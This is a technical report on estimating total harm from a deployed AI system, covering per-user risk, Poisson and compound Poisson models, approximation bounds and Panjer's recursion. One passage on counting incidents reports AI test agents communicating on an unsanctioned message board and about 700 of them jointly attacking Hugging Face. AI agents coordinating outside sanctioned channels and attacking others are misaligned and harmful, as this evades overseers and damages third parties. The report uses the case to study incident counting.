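# Modelling total harm from a deployed AI system when users' risks differ and are uncertain

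## The counting problem and the concepts it needs

When a company releases an AI system to the public, some users may come to harm, and some may harm others. Modelling the total harm starts with rough estimates of each user's risk. From these, the modeller works out how many harms to expect over a stated period and how likely the total is to fall well above or below that number. Insurers have long faced the same problem. Each policyholder has a small chance of making a claim, these chances differ and aren't known exactly, and the insurer must hold reserves to cover the total. Much of the mathematics comes from insurance, and the rest from probability theory.

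Scale makes the problem hard for AI developers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ChatGPT's weekly users of 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. If 100 million users each face a risk of one in ten million, the risk to any one of them is negligible, but the developer should expect ten harms. Testing before release cannot directly show whether eighteen harms, or none, would be surprising, because evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

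Risk assessments often calculate only the expected total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the average harm per success, then adds up the results over the different routes of attack. This gives a mean, but estimating how far the actual total could be from it requires more information.

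### Harms, incidents and per-user risk

Here, a harm is one defined bad outcome to one person within a stated period, such as one death or one hospital admission for self-harm in a calendar year. The choice of outcome can change the count greatly. Mengesha and colleagues specify in every question who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. In their case study of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they estimated that there were about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which the system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They also searched the OECD's database of AI incidents in the news. After removing duplicates and composite stories, they found three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for the same year, with a harm count of four. Some of the gap must come from harms that never reached the press, but the figures also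 differ because one counts bad replies and the other counts injured people.

An incident is one event with one cause that produces one or more harms. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include a set of circumstances or a sequence of events. The distinction between harms and incidents matters most when one event has many victims. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (WXXI News, 2026) cites authorities as saying that in February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to warn the police about her conversations with ChatGPT; OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions. If the allegations hold, and a harm is defined as the death of someone other than the user,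 this case counts as one user, one incident and eight harms.

Incident databases do not separate the number of incidents from the number of harms. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found twelve matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Laws that apply to one incident at a time have the opposite problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together, so harms spread thinly over many users can stay below the threshold however large their total.

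The per-user risk, p_i, is the probability that user i's use of the system leads to harm in the period, whether to the user or to someone else. The lawsuits listed in Hindustan Times's *From murders to suicides* include both kinds of harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, which OpenAI denies. A widow alleges that ChatGPT enabled the shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. A developer that counted only risks to users would leave out the second case, and could miss both if it counted only its own costs. *RADE* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how efficiently a system can run once its failures are priced, warns that such accounting can make a system look better than it is when its victims are owed little or no compensation.

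"Leads to" in the definition of p_i is a causal claim. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will die by suicide in any year with or without a chatbot, so Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. Nobody observes an individual's risk, either. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), written about medicine, explains that a model's estimate for one patient is the probability of the event among patients with the same recorded characteristics. A user's p_i likewise describes everyone who looks the same to the developer, and better information could split that group into people with quite different risks.

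### A deployment with three groups of users

The following invented deployment has three such groups. Its numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

| Group | Users | Risk per user | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Middle risk | 1,000,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 20 |
| High risk | 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 |
| Total | 101,010,000 | | 60 |

The expected number of harms, λ, is the sum of all the per-user risks, which here is 60. Half of it comes from the smallest group, the high-risk users, who make up about one user in ten thousand. A developer who overlooks 10,000 high-risk users misses 30 expected harms, while overlooking 10,000 low-risk users misses only 0.001.

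The average risk over all users, about 6 in 10 million, hides how concentrated the risk is among a few people. *RADE* points out that a system can meet every target on average while failing much more often for one group. Small tests can miss this concentration too, since a trial with 10,000 randomly drawn users would include about one high-risk user on average and would have a 37% chance of including none. Jones and colleagues found a similar concentration among queries, where much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the bad behaviour.

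### Three things called uncertainty

A developer who calls the risk in this deployment "uncertain" could mean that users differ, with a high-risk user having 30,000 times the risk of a low-risk one. The developer could also mean that the true figures are unknown, so the 3 in 1,000 might really be 1 or 9 in 1,000. Or the developer could mean that the total would vary from year to year by chance, even if every figure in the table were right.

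Variability and uncertainty are easy to confuse, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells its risk assessors to keep them separate. EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) uses "variability" for differences between people, places and times, and "uncertainty" for lack of knowledge. It gives the example of lead in drinking water. People drink different amounts of water, and a survey can describe those differences but not eliminate them. How much of the lead passes from the water into the blood is poorly known, and research can reduce that uncertainty.

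The third concept is chance. In *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis*, Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick (2012) distinguish differences between people (heterogeneity), ignorance (parameter uncertainty) and chance (stochastic uncertainty) in medical decision models. They also include uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. Elsewhere the usual words are "epistemic" for ignorance and "aleatory" for chance. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes aleatory uncertainty as variability inherent in a system, meaning fluctuation that would occur even under fully known conditions. The EPA uses "variability" in a different sense.

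Whether chance or ignorance of the parameters contributes more uncertainty depends on the process. In epidemics, chance can contribute a great deal. Penn, Pakkanen and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, found that forecasts which allow only for ignorance of the parameters significantly understate the possible spread in outbreak size. Each infection can cause more infections, so chance differences early in an outbreak grow. Harms to unconnected users of an AI system don't usually multiply this way, and when tens of harms are expected, the uncertainty due to chance is modest.

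### Mean, variance and the Poisson distribution

X_i is the number of harms that user i's use leads to, which we assume for now is either 0 or 1. The total number of harms, N, is the sum of all the X_i.

The mean of a random number is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For one high-risk user, the mean is 0.003 × 1 + 0.997 × 0 = 0.003, the same as the risk. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For a number that can only be 0 or 1, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a 1, so the variance for the same user is 0.003 × 0.997 = 0.002991. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures spread in the same units as the count.

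Two users' outcomes are independent if learning one of them leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that both users come to or cause harm is then the product of their risks, which for two high-risk users is 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009. Variances of independent quantities add. Each user's variance, p(1 − p), is almost exactly p when p is small, so the variance of the total in the example is just under 60 and the standard deviation is about 7.7.

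The Poisson distribution is the standard model for a count of many independent, individually unlikely events. It has a single parameter, λ, which is both its mean and its variance, and the probability of exactly k events is

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The mean number of events is often mistaken for the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and puts the probability of at least one harmful output at approximately 1. The mean, λ, is 1, but if the outputs are independent, the probability of no harmful outputs in a day is e^(−1), or about 0.37, so the probability of at least one is about 0.63.

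The formula also answers the question about the hundred million users with ten expected harms. If their outcomes are independent, the probability of a year with no harm is about 1 in 22,000, and the probability of eighteen or more harms is about 1.4%. For the whole deployment, with λ = 60, the total lies between 45 and 75 about 95% of the time.

The Poisson distribution is only an approximation here, partly because it puts some probability on a user producing two harms when X_i cannot exceed 1. Total variation distance measures the error as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For one high-risk user, the difference is largest for the event "exactly one harm". Its true probability is 0.003 and the Poisson formula gives 0.003 × e^(−0.003) ≈ 0.002991, so the distance is about 0.000009. When the distance between a forecast and the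 truth is at most 0.01, every probability in the forecast is right to within one percentage point, including the probability of more than 75 harms. An error of that size can still be large relative to the probability of a very rare event. A true probability of 1 in 1,000 could be forecast as zero or as eleven times its real size. Probability theorems bound the distance for a whole population when the risks are known and the users are independent.

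### What dependence changes

The expected count is the sum of the users' individual probabilities of harm, whether or not the harms are independent. For two high-risk users, each with a 0.003 probability of harm, independence means that exactly one harm occurs with probability 2 × 0.003 × 0.997 = 0.005982 and two occur with probability 0.000009. The mean is therefore 0.005982 + 2 × 0.000009 = 0.006. If a common cause instead harms either both users or neither, two harms occur with probability 0.003. The mean is still 0.006, but the variance doubles from 0.005982 to 0.011964.

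The difference is much larger with more users. The 10,000 high-risk users produce an average of 30 harms a year, whether their outcomes are independent or all decided by one common cause. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 5.5. If one common cause decides them all, there is a 99.7% chance of no harm in the year and a 0.3% chance of 10,000 harms, and the standard deviation is about 547. Readers cannot distinguish these two situations from an assessment that reports only "30 expected harms".

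Real dependence is far weaker than that, but it does not need to be strong. The variance of the total is

Var(N) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) + 2 Σ Cov(X_i, X_j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of users, and the covariance, Cov(X_i, X_j), is the probability that both users' use leads to harm minus what that probability would be under independence. The first sum has about 101 million terms and comes to just under 60. The second has about 5 × 10^15 terms. An average covariance of only 10^(−14) would add roughly 100 to the variance and so more than double it. Between two users at the average risk, that is a correlation of less than two in a hundred million, which no study of individual users could hope to detect.

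There are plain reasons to expect at least that much. The EPA handbook warns that correlations can make seemingly unrelated failures coincide. In its example, two components in a nuclear plant lack the same washer because the same new employee assembled both. Users of one AI system share the same model. Using figures that OpenAI published and several simplifying assumptions, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded undesirably in about 60% of conversations about suicide or self-harm until July 2025, about 20% during August and September, and about 8% from October. Those changes reached everyone on the default model at about the same time, as would a change for the worse.

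A developer's ignorance can link users' risks just as strongly. If all the estimates in the table rest on the same flawed evaluation, they are likely to be wrong in the same direction, by an unknown multiplier called the shared factor here. If the expected count is estimated at 60, an error of a factor of two would make it 30 or 120. Chance alone moves a Poisson count with a mean of 60 by more than 15 only about one time in twenty.

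## Counts when every user's risk is known

Suppose that the developer knows every user's risk exactly and that the users' outcomes are independent. The total number of harms, N, is then uncertain only because of chance, and the individual risks determine its distribution. This is the Poisson binomial distribution, which describes a count of independent yes-or-no events whose probabilities can differ. If all the probabilities are equal, it becomes the ordinary binomial distribution. The Poisson distribution, despite the similar name, is only an approximation to it.

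### Adding users one at a time

*The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives the probability of exactly k harms as a sum over all sets of k users. Each term is the probability that harm results from every set member's use and from nobody else's. The formula is correct, but for a large deployment it has too many terms to sum directly. The three-group example has 101,010,000 users, who form about 10^398 sets of 60.

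A much faster method adds the users one at a time. Let P_m(k) be the probability that the first m users produce exactly k harms. There are two ways to reach k harms after user m. Either the earlier users produced k and user m produces none, or the earlier users produced k − 1 and user m produces one. Since the users are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P_m(k) = (1 − p_m) P_{m−1}(k) + p_m P_{m−1}(k − 1)

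The recursion starts with no users, so the probability of zero harms is 1. For three users with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it runs as follows.

| Users added | 0 harms | 1 harm | 2 harms | 3 harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Second (0.2) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | |
| Third (0.3) | 0.504 | 0.398 | 0.092 | 0.006 |

For example, the 0.398 in the last row is 0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.72. The order of the users doesn't affect that row.

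Calculating the probability of k harms doesn't require the probabilities of larger totals, so the developer can stop at any total high enough for the purpose. For the three-group deployment, stopping at 150 harms takes about 15 billion small steps, which an ordinary computer can easily do. Grouping users makes the calculation even faster. Users in the same group have the same risk, so each group's count is binomial, and the developer only has to combine three binomial distributions.

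An exact answer is therefore available whenever the risks are known. The Poisson approximation is still useful because it needs only one number, λ, rather than the whole list of risks. Its accuracy depends on how the risks are distributed among the users.

### Why differences between users reduce the variance

Each user contributes p_i(1 − p_i), or p_i − p_i², to the variance of the total. Adding these up gives

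Var(N) = λ − Σp_i²

A Poisson distribution with the same mean has variance λ, so it always overstates the variance, by Σp_i².

When users are independent and their risks are known, the total number of harms is more predictable if risks are unequal than if everyone has the same risk, for the same expected number of harms. Take two users with one expected harm between them. If each has a risk of 0.5, the total can be 0, 1 or 2, and its variance is 0.5. If the risks are as unequal as possible, with one user at 1 and the other at 0, the total is always 1 and its variance is zero.

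The general formula, which Tang and Tang also give, compares the actual users with an equal number of users who all have the average risk, p̄ = λ/n:

Var(N) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)²

The first term is the variance when all n users have the same risk. The second, which is subtracted, is the sum of the squared differences from the average risk. For the three users in the table, the average risk is 0.2, the first term is 0.48 and the second is 0.02, so the variance is 0.46.

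The statistician Wassily Hoeffding studied this effect in the 1950s in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. He treats it as well known that equal probabilities maximise the variance, and proves stronger results. One of them, as Tang and Tang state it, is that for any number k that is at least λ, the probability of more than k harms is never higher with unequal risks than with equal risks and the same mean. The same holds for the probability of k or fewer harms when k is at most λ − 1.

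This result also shows the direction of the Poisson approximation's error. Tang and Tang use Hoeffding's theorem to show that a binomial distribution with a fixed mean spreads out as the number of trials grows. Its limit is the Poisson distribution, which is therefore more spread out than any of these binomials. If the users are independent and their risks are correct, a Poisson forecast can overstate the probability of exceeding a threshold at or above the mean, but cannot understate it.

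In the three-group deployment, the differences in risk barely reduce the variance. Σp_i² is about 0.0904, nearly all of it from the high-risk group (10,000 × 0.003² = 0.09), so the variance is 59.91. If all 101,010,000 users had the same risk, it would be 59.99996. The standard deviation falls only from 7.746 to 7.740, even though some users have 30,000 times the risk of others.

### A fixed list of users and a random draw

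So far the developer has known each user's risk. If the users are instead independent random draws from a large population, differences between them have no effect on the distribution of the count.

If 100 of 200 users have a risk of 0.3 and the other 100 have no risk, the expected count is 30 and the variance is 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21. If the developer instead draws each of the 200 users at random from a population in which half the people have a risk of 0.3 and half have none, each user's probability of harm before the draw is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the outcomes are independent. The total is then binomial, with 200 trials and a probability of 0.15, and its variance is 200 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5. A population in which everyone had a risk of 0.15 would give the same distribution.

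The extra 4.5 comes from not knowing how many high-risk users the draw will include. That number has a variance of 50, and each high-risk user adds 0.3 expected harms, which gives 50 × 0.3² = 4.5. The fixed list always has 100 high-risk users, so it lacks this variation. Tang and Tang note the same effect in survey sampling, where a stratified sample, which takes a set number of people from each community, gives more precise results than a simple random sample.

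The mistaken intuition may arise because a person picked at random from a mixed population carries an additional uncertainty, namely which kind of person they are. That uncertainty raises the variance only back up to its level in a population with equal risks, provided that the draws are independent and the developer knows the make-up of the population.

A developer who has a risk estimate for each existing account is closer to the fixed-list case. The random draw is the better model for people who will sign up next year. If the number of new users is also random, with a Poisson distribution, and the users are independent draws, the number of harms has exactly a Poisson distribution, whatever the mix of risks.

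### How close the Poisson distribution comes

For a fixed list, the Poisson distribution is an approximation, and total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability, again measures its error. Sason (2012), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective of the Poisson Approximation via the Chen-Stein Method*, gives an equivalent formula for counts:

d = ½ Σ_k |P(N = k) − e^(−λ) λ^k / k!|

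Some authors leave out the ½, which doubles every distance and every bound. Le Cam (1960), in *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution*, uses the doubled version, and so his bound appears there as 2Σp_i². MathWorld's *Le Cam's Inequality* also has the 2, because it bounds the sum of the absolute differences without halving it. With the ½, Le Cam's bound is

d ≤ Σp_i²

The proof replaces each user's yes-or-no outcome, X_i, with an independent Poisson count that has the same mean, p_i, one user at a time. After the last replacement, the total is a sum of independent Poisson counts, so it is Poisson with mean λ. *Poisson approximation* (Novak, 2019) gives the distance between one user's outcome and its replacement as p_i(1 − e^(−p_i)), which is at most p_i². The other users' terms stay the same and are independent of the one being replaced, so each replacement changes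 the distribution of the total by no more than this distance. The errors therefore add up to at most Σp_i².

Le Cam's bound works well when few harms are expected, but it is too loose when λ is large. For the three-group deployment it allows an error of nine percentage points, even though the Poisson variance is off by only 0.15%. Adding a second, identical deployment would double the bound but leave the relative error in the variance unchanged.

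Le Cam knew that a better bound was possible. He also proved one that falls as λ grows, for the case in which no risk exceeds 1/4. Barbour and Chen (2014), in *Stein's (magic) method*, restate it as 8 min(1, 1/λ) Σp_i². In 1984 Barbour and Peter Hall removed both the 8 and the condition on the largest risk, and they added a lower bound. In the form that Sason gives, their result is

(1/32) min(1, 1/λ) Σp_i² ≤ d ≤ ((1 − e^(−λ))/λ) Σp_i²

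For large λ, e^(−λ) is negligible and the upper bound is Σp_i²/λ. For λ well below 1 it is close to Le Cam's Σp_i².

The factor 1/λ comes from Stein's method, which Barbour and Chen explain in a few lines. If Z has a Poisson distribution with mean λ, then for any bounded function f the average of λf(Z + 1) equals the average of Z f(Z). The method measures how nearly N satisfies the same equation. Let N_i be the number of harms from everyone except user i. The average of N f(N) is then the sum over all users of p_i times the average of f(N_i + 1). The average of λf(N + 1) is the same sum with f(N_i + X_i + 1) in place of f(N_i + 1). The two expressions for user i differ only if X_i = 1, which has probability p_i, so user i adds at most p_i² times the largest step in f between neighbouring integers to the gap between the two averages. For each event, there is a function f for which this gap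 is exactly the error in the Poisson approximation to the event's probability. Barbour and Chen show that these functions have steps of at most min(1, 1/λ), and multiplying this by Σp_i² gives the bound.

Less formally, replacing a user's outcome with a Poisson count doesn't change the mean but raises the variance by p_i². An extra 0.09 matters a lot if the total variance is 0.1 and very little if it is 60.

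Factors of 2 are easy to lose between the two conventions, but the constants can be checked on a case with a known answer. With a single user, λ = p, and the upper bound becomes p(1 − e^(−p)), which is exactly the distance that Novak gives. Choi and Xia, who compared binomial and Poisson approximations, print the same two bounds as Sason. Tang and Tang print the upper bound with an additional 2 in the denominator, which cannot be right. For one user with a risk of 0.3, their version would limit the distance to 0.039, but the actual distance is 0.078. Leaving out the ½ in the definition does not fix this, since that would make the actual distance larger still.

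The lower bound is never more than a factor of 32 below the upper bound, so the approximation cannot be much better than the upper bound implies. Later work has narrowed the gap. For large λ, the lower bound in *Improved Lower Bounds on the Total Variation Distance for the Poisson Approximation* (2013) is smaller than the true distance by a factor of about 2.55. According to Novak, the distance approaches about 0.24 times Σp_i²/λ when λ is large and Σp_i²/λ is small. In the three-group deployment, the upper bound is 0.0015 and the distance is about 0.0004, so no probability in the Poisson forecast is wrong by more than 0.15 percentage points, and the largest error is probably about 0.04 points.

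### The risk-weighted average risk

For large λ, all of these results depend on the same ratio, Σp_i²/Σp_i. This is the risk-weighted average risk, in which each user counts in proportion to their risk. If the same year were repeated many times and one of the resulting harms were picked at random, this would be the average risk of the user whose use led to it.

In the three-group deployment, half of the expected harms come from users with a risk of 0.003 and the rest from users with far lower risks, so the average risk weighted by share of expected harms is just over 0.0015. The unweighted average is about 0.0000006, roughly 2,500 times smaller.

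The average user's risk is a poor guide to the accuracy of the approximation because adding people with almost no risk lowers the average but barely affects the error. Adding a billion users with no risk would cut the average by a factor of about eleven without changing the distribution of the total or the error. These users contribute nothing to Σp_i² or Σp_i, so the risk-weighted average doesn't change either.

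The total has variance λ − Σp_i² and mean λ, so its variance-to-mean ratio is 1 minus the risk-weighted average risk, Σp_i²/λ. If this average is 0.0015, the Poisson variance λ exceeds the true variance by 0.15% of λ.

In his proof for large λ, Le Cam compares the total with a binomial distribution before comparing it with a Poisson. The binomial has (Σp_i)²/Σp_i² trials, each with a probability equal to the risk-weighted average risk, which gives it the same mean and variance as the real total. In this sense, the 101 million users in the three-group deployment behave like about 40,000 users who each have a risk of 0.0015.

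### When a hundred users carry half the risk

Suppose the 30 expected harms in the high-risk group come from 100 users with a risk of 0.3 each, instead of 10,000 users with a risk of 0.003 each, and the other two groups stay the same. The Poisson approximation becomes much less accurate, even though the expected count is still 60 and the average user's risk rises by only about 0.01%, because the deployment has 9,900 fewer users.

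| | 10,000 users at 0.003 | 100 users at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count, λ | 60 | 60 |
| Average user's risk | 0.000000594 | 0.000000594 |
| Σp_i² | 0.0904 | 9.0004 |
| Risk-weighted average risk | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| True variance | 59.9 | 51.0 |
| Le Cam's upper bound | 0.09 | 9 |
| Barbour–Hall upper bound | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| Barbour–Hall lower bound | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Approximate distance | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

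Le Cam's bound of 9 is useless here because the distance between two probability distributions cannot exceed 1. The Barbour–Hall upper bound guarantees that no Poisson probability is wrong by more than 15 percentage points. A normal approximation to both distributions gives an actual distance of about 0.04. The error is largest for totals close to the mean. For example, the probability of between 53 and 67 harms is about 71%, but the Poisson distribution gives 67%.

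For high totals, the difference is smaller in percentage points but larger in relative terms. The Poisson distribution puts the probability of more than 75 harms at about 2.6%, while the true probability is about 1.7%. The Poisson forecast is too high, as Hoeffding's theorem implies. The overestimate comes from a known mistake in the variance, and a developer who accepts it as a safety margin gets no protection from it if the users turn out not to be independent.

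Le Cam remarks that the Poisson approximation remains good even when some probabilities are near 1/4, as long as they add relatively little to λ. For example, adding a single user with a risk of 0.3 to the original three-group deployment would double Σp_i², since 0.3² is 0.09, as much as all 10,000 high-risk users contribute together. But the risk-weighted average risk would still be only 0.003, and the Poisson distribution would be accurate to within 0.3 percentage points. The hundred users at 0.3 cause a problem because they account for half of all the expected harms.

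### Counting the high-risk users exactly

The developer can fix the problem by treating the high-risk users separately. In the example, the number of harms from the 100 users has a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a probability of 0.3. If their risks differed, the recursion would give the exact distribution in 100 rounds. The count for everyone else is approximately Poisson with a mean of 30. The two counts are independent, so the probability of k harms in total is

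P(N = k) = Σ_j P(H = j) P(R = k − j)

where H is the number of harms from the high-risk group, R is the number from the remaining users, and j runs from 0 to k. The variance is 21 from the first part and 30 from the second, which gives the correct 51.

This works because, in Le Cam's replacement argument, all the error comes from replacing a user's yes-or-no outcome with a Poisson count. A user whose outcome stays as it is adds none, so only the low-risk and middle-risk groups now contribute. Their Σp_i² is 0.000401 and their expected count is 30, so the Barbour–Hall bound limits the error to about 0.000013, or roughly 1 in 75,000. The limit was 0.15 when the Poisson count included the 100 users.

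The developer can choose a risk cutoff, count users above it exactly, and use the Poisson approximation for the rest. The error is then at most the risk-weighted average risk of the remaining users. This average cannot exceed the highest risk among them, so a cutoff of 0.01 keeps the error to at most 0.01. A higher cutoff is often enough, because the average may be far below the maximum.

A cruder correction needs only the mean and the variance. Tang and Tang describe a translated Poisson distribution, which adds a fixed number to a Poisson count to match the mean and nearly match the variance. Here the fixed number is 9 and the Poisson count has a mean of 51, so the total has a mean of 60 and a variance of 51. The error is at most about 0.023, according to a bound that Novak cites. Under the corrected distribution, the probability of more than 75 harms is about 1.8%, close to the true 1.7%.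 The correction makes fewer than nine harms impossible, but this matters little when the mean is 60. Separate counting is more accurate and takes hardly more work once the developer has identified the high-risk users.

Both corrections assume that the group has exactly 100 members. If the developer knows only that about one user in a million belongs to it, and the users are independent draws from such a population, the size of the group varies with a standard deviation of about 10. This brings the variance of the total back to 60, and the plain Poisson distribution is almost exactly right.

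## Repeated harms and incidents with several victims

The count so far includes at most one harm per user. But a hospital can admit the same person for self-harm twice in a year, and one attack can injure many people. In both cases, the expected number of harms is higher than the sum of the per-user risks. Incidents with several victims also make the total much harder to predict, but repeated harms to one user do not necessarily have this effect.

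### From messages to users

Developers can test single messages or conversations more easily than a year of someone's use, so they often start with a risk per message. Suppose that a user sends n messages and that message t leads to harm with probability q_t, independently of the others. The probability that no message leads to harm is the product of the terms (1 − q_t), so the per-user risk is

p_i = 1 − Π(1 − q_t)

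When the total risk is small, the product formula gives almost the same result as adding up the q_t. For a user who sends 1,000 messages, each with a risk of 3 in a million, the formula gives a per-user risk of 0.002996, and adding gives 0.003. If the risk per message is 1 in 1,000, adding gives 1, which would mean certain harm, while the formula gives 0.632.

The sum of the q_t is m, the expected number of harms from that user. The developer needs m to forecast the total for an outcome that can recur, such as a hospital admission. A user can die only once, so the expected number of deaths caused to that user equals the probability of such a death, which the developer needs the product formula to calculate.

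When each message carries a small risk, the number of harms from one user is approximately Poisson with mean m. The probability of at least one harm is then 1 − e^(−m), and the expected number of harms is m/(1 − e^(−m)) times that probability.

| Expected harms from one user, m | Probability of at least one | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.002996 | 1.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 1.27 |
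| 1 | 0.632 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 2.31 |

The factor is also the average number of harms among users who have at least one. It makes no practical difference to the three-group deployment, where the highest risk is 0.003, but it matters for the variant in which 100 users each have a risk of 0.3. If their harms can recur in this way, the expected number per user is −ln(1 − 0.3), or 0.357, and the expected total for the group is about 36 harms instead of 30.

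These factors depend on the messages being independent. Suppose each user sends 1,000 messages and the average risk per message is 1 in 1,000, but only one user in ten is susceptible, with a risk of 1 in 100 per message, and the others have no risk. Expected harms still average one per user. Almost every susceptible user is harmed and nobody else is, so the average per-user risk is about 10% rather than 63%, and the factor is about 10 rather than 1.58. A developer who knows only the average risk per message can estimate the expected number of harms correctly and still greatly overestimate how many people are affected.

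If each user on a fixed list has an independent Poisson number of harms, the total is exactly Poisson, and its mean is the sum of the users' means. Its variance therefore equals its mean, even though the same user can be harmed more than once. The variance exceeds the mean only when harms cluster because one makes others more likely or one event causes several.

### Counting agents, incidents and victims

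To model clusters, the developer has to decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

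The attack was one incident against one organisation, and neither 700 nor 1,200 is an estimate of how many people it harmed. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so a sum of its customers' risks would not have included the attack.

A forecast depends heavily on what is counted as one incident. A modeller who treated the 700 agents as 700 independent incidents, and expected the same rate the following year, would forecast between about 650 and 750 incidents with 95% probability. A modeller who counted one incident, and expected one a year, would forecast a 37% chance of no incidents the following year. Only the second forecast makes sense, because the agents were coordinating with one another.

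### Building the compound Poisson distribution

Let M be the number of incidents in the period, with a Poisson distribution and mean ν. Each incident has a random size, Y, which is the number of harms it produces. The total is

N = Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_M

If the sizes all follow the same distribution and are independent of one another and of M, N has a compound Poisson distribution. Insurers model claims the same way. In Hartman's lecture notes for actuaries, *Aggregate Loss Models*, M corresponds to the frequency of claims and Y to their severity.

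When each user causes at most one incident, the per-user risks sum to ν, the expected number of incidents, and no longer to the expected number of harms. The Poisson distribution for M is then an approximation, for the same reasons as before.

The mean and variance follow from sorting the incidents by size. Let f_y be the probability that an incident produces exactly y harms. The number of incidents of that size is Poisson with mean νf_y, and the numbers for different sizes are independent. Together these incidents contribute y harms each, so their contribution has mean yνf_y. Its variance is y²νf_y, because multiplying a quantity by y multiplies its variance by y². Adding up over all sizes gives

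E[N] = νE[Y]

Var(N) = νE[Y²]

Suppose the developer expects 20 incidents with an average of three harms each, so the expected total is 60, as in the three-group deployment. Suppose also that incident sizes follow a geometric distribution, so each harm has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another in the same incident. An incident then causes exactly y harms with probability (1/3)(2/3)^(y−1), the variance of Y is 6, and E[Y²] is 6 + 3² = 15. The variance of the total is 20 × 15 = 300, five times that of a Poisson count with the same mean.

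Hartman's general formula, which also works when M is not Poisson, splits this variance into two parts, E[M]Var(Y) + Var(M)E[Y]² in this report's notation. Variation in the number of harms per incident contributes 20 × 6 = 120, and variation in the number of incidents contributes 20 × 9 = 180. Even if every incident produced exactly three harms, the variance would still be three times the mean.

The variance-to-mean ratio is E[Y²]/E[Y], which is the average size of the incident that harmed a randomly chosen victim. In the example it is 5, although the average incident has only 3 victims, because larger incidents contain more of the people who might be chosen.

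### The same mean with different incidents

A deployment can produce several kinds of incident, each with its own rate and size distribution. Hartman gives a theorem for this case. If the kinds are independent and the total harm from each is compound Poisson, the combined total is also compound Poisson. Its rate is the sum of the separate rates, and its size distribution is the average of the separate distributions, weighted by their rates. For example, if we expect 50 single-victim incidents and one ten-victim incident a year, the combined rate is 51 a year, and on average one incident in 51 has ten victims.

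The following invented deployments all have 60 expected harms a year.

| Expected incidents a year | Variance | Chance of more than 75 harms |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with one victim | 60 | 2.6% |
| 50 with one victim, 1 with ten | 150 | 11% |
| 20 with three victims | 180 | 11% |
| 20 with geometric sizes, mean 3 | 300 | 18% |
| 50 with one victim, 0.01 with a thousand | 10,050 | 1% |

In the second row, a single expected incident accounts for two-thirds of the variance. When incident sizes are geometric, the total lies between about 30 and 97 in 95% of years, compared with between 45 and 75 when every incident has one victim.

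The last row has by far the largest variance but the smallest chance of more than 75 harms. In 99 years out of 100 there is no large incident and the total is close to 50, while in the remaining year it exceeds a thousand. The mean and variance do not show this pattern, so a developer who wants the probability of exceeding a threshold needs the whole distribution.

### Panjer's recursion

The direct way to calculate that distribution is to take each possible number of incidents, work out the distribution of their combined size, and average the results using the Poisson probabilities. Combining sizes takes one convolution (the calculation that gives the distribution of a sum) for every added incident. Panjer (1981), in *Recursive Evaluation of a Family of Compound Distributions*, points out that this becomes unwieldy when the expected number of claims is large. His recursion avoids it by calculating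 each probability from those for smaller totals:

P(N = 0) = e^(−ν)

P(N = k) = (ν/k) Σ_j j f_j P(N = k − j)

where j runs from 1 to k.

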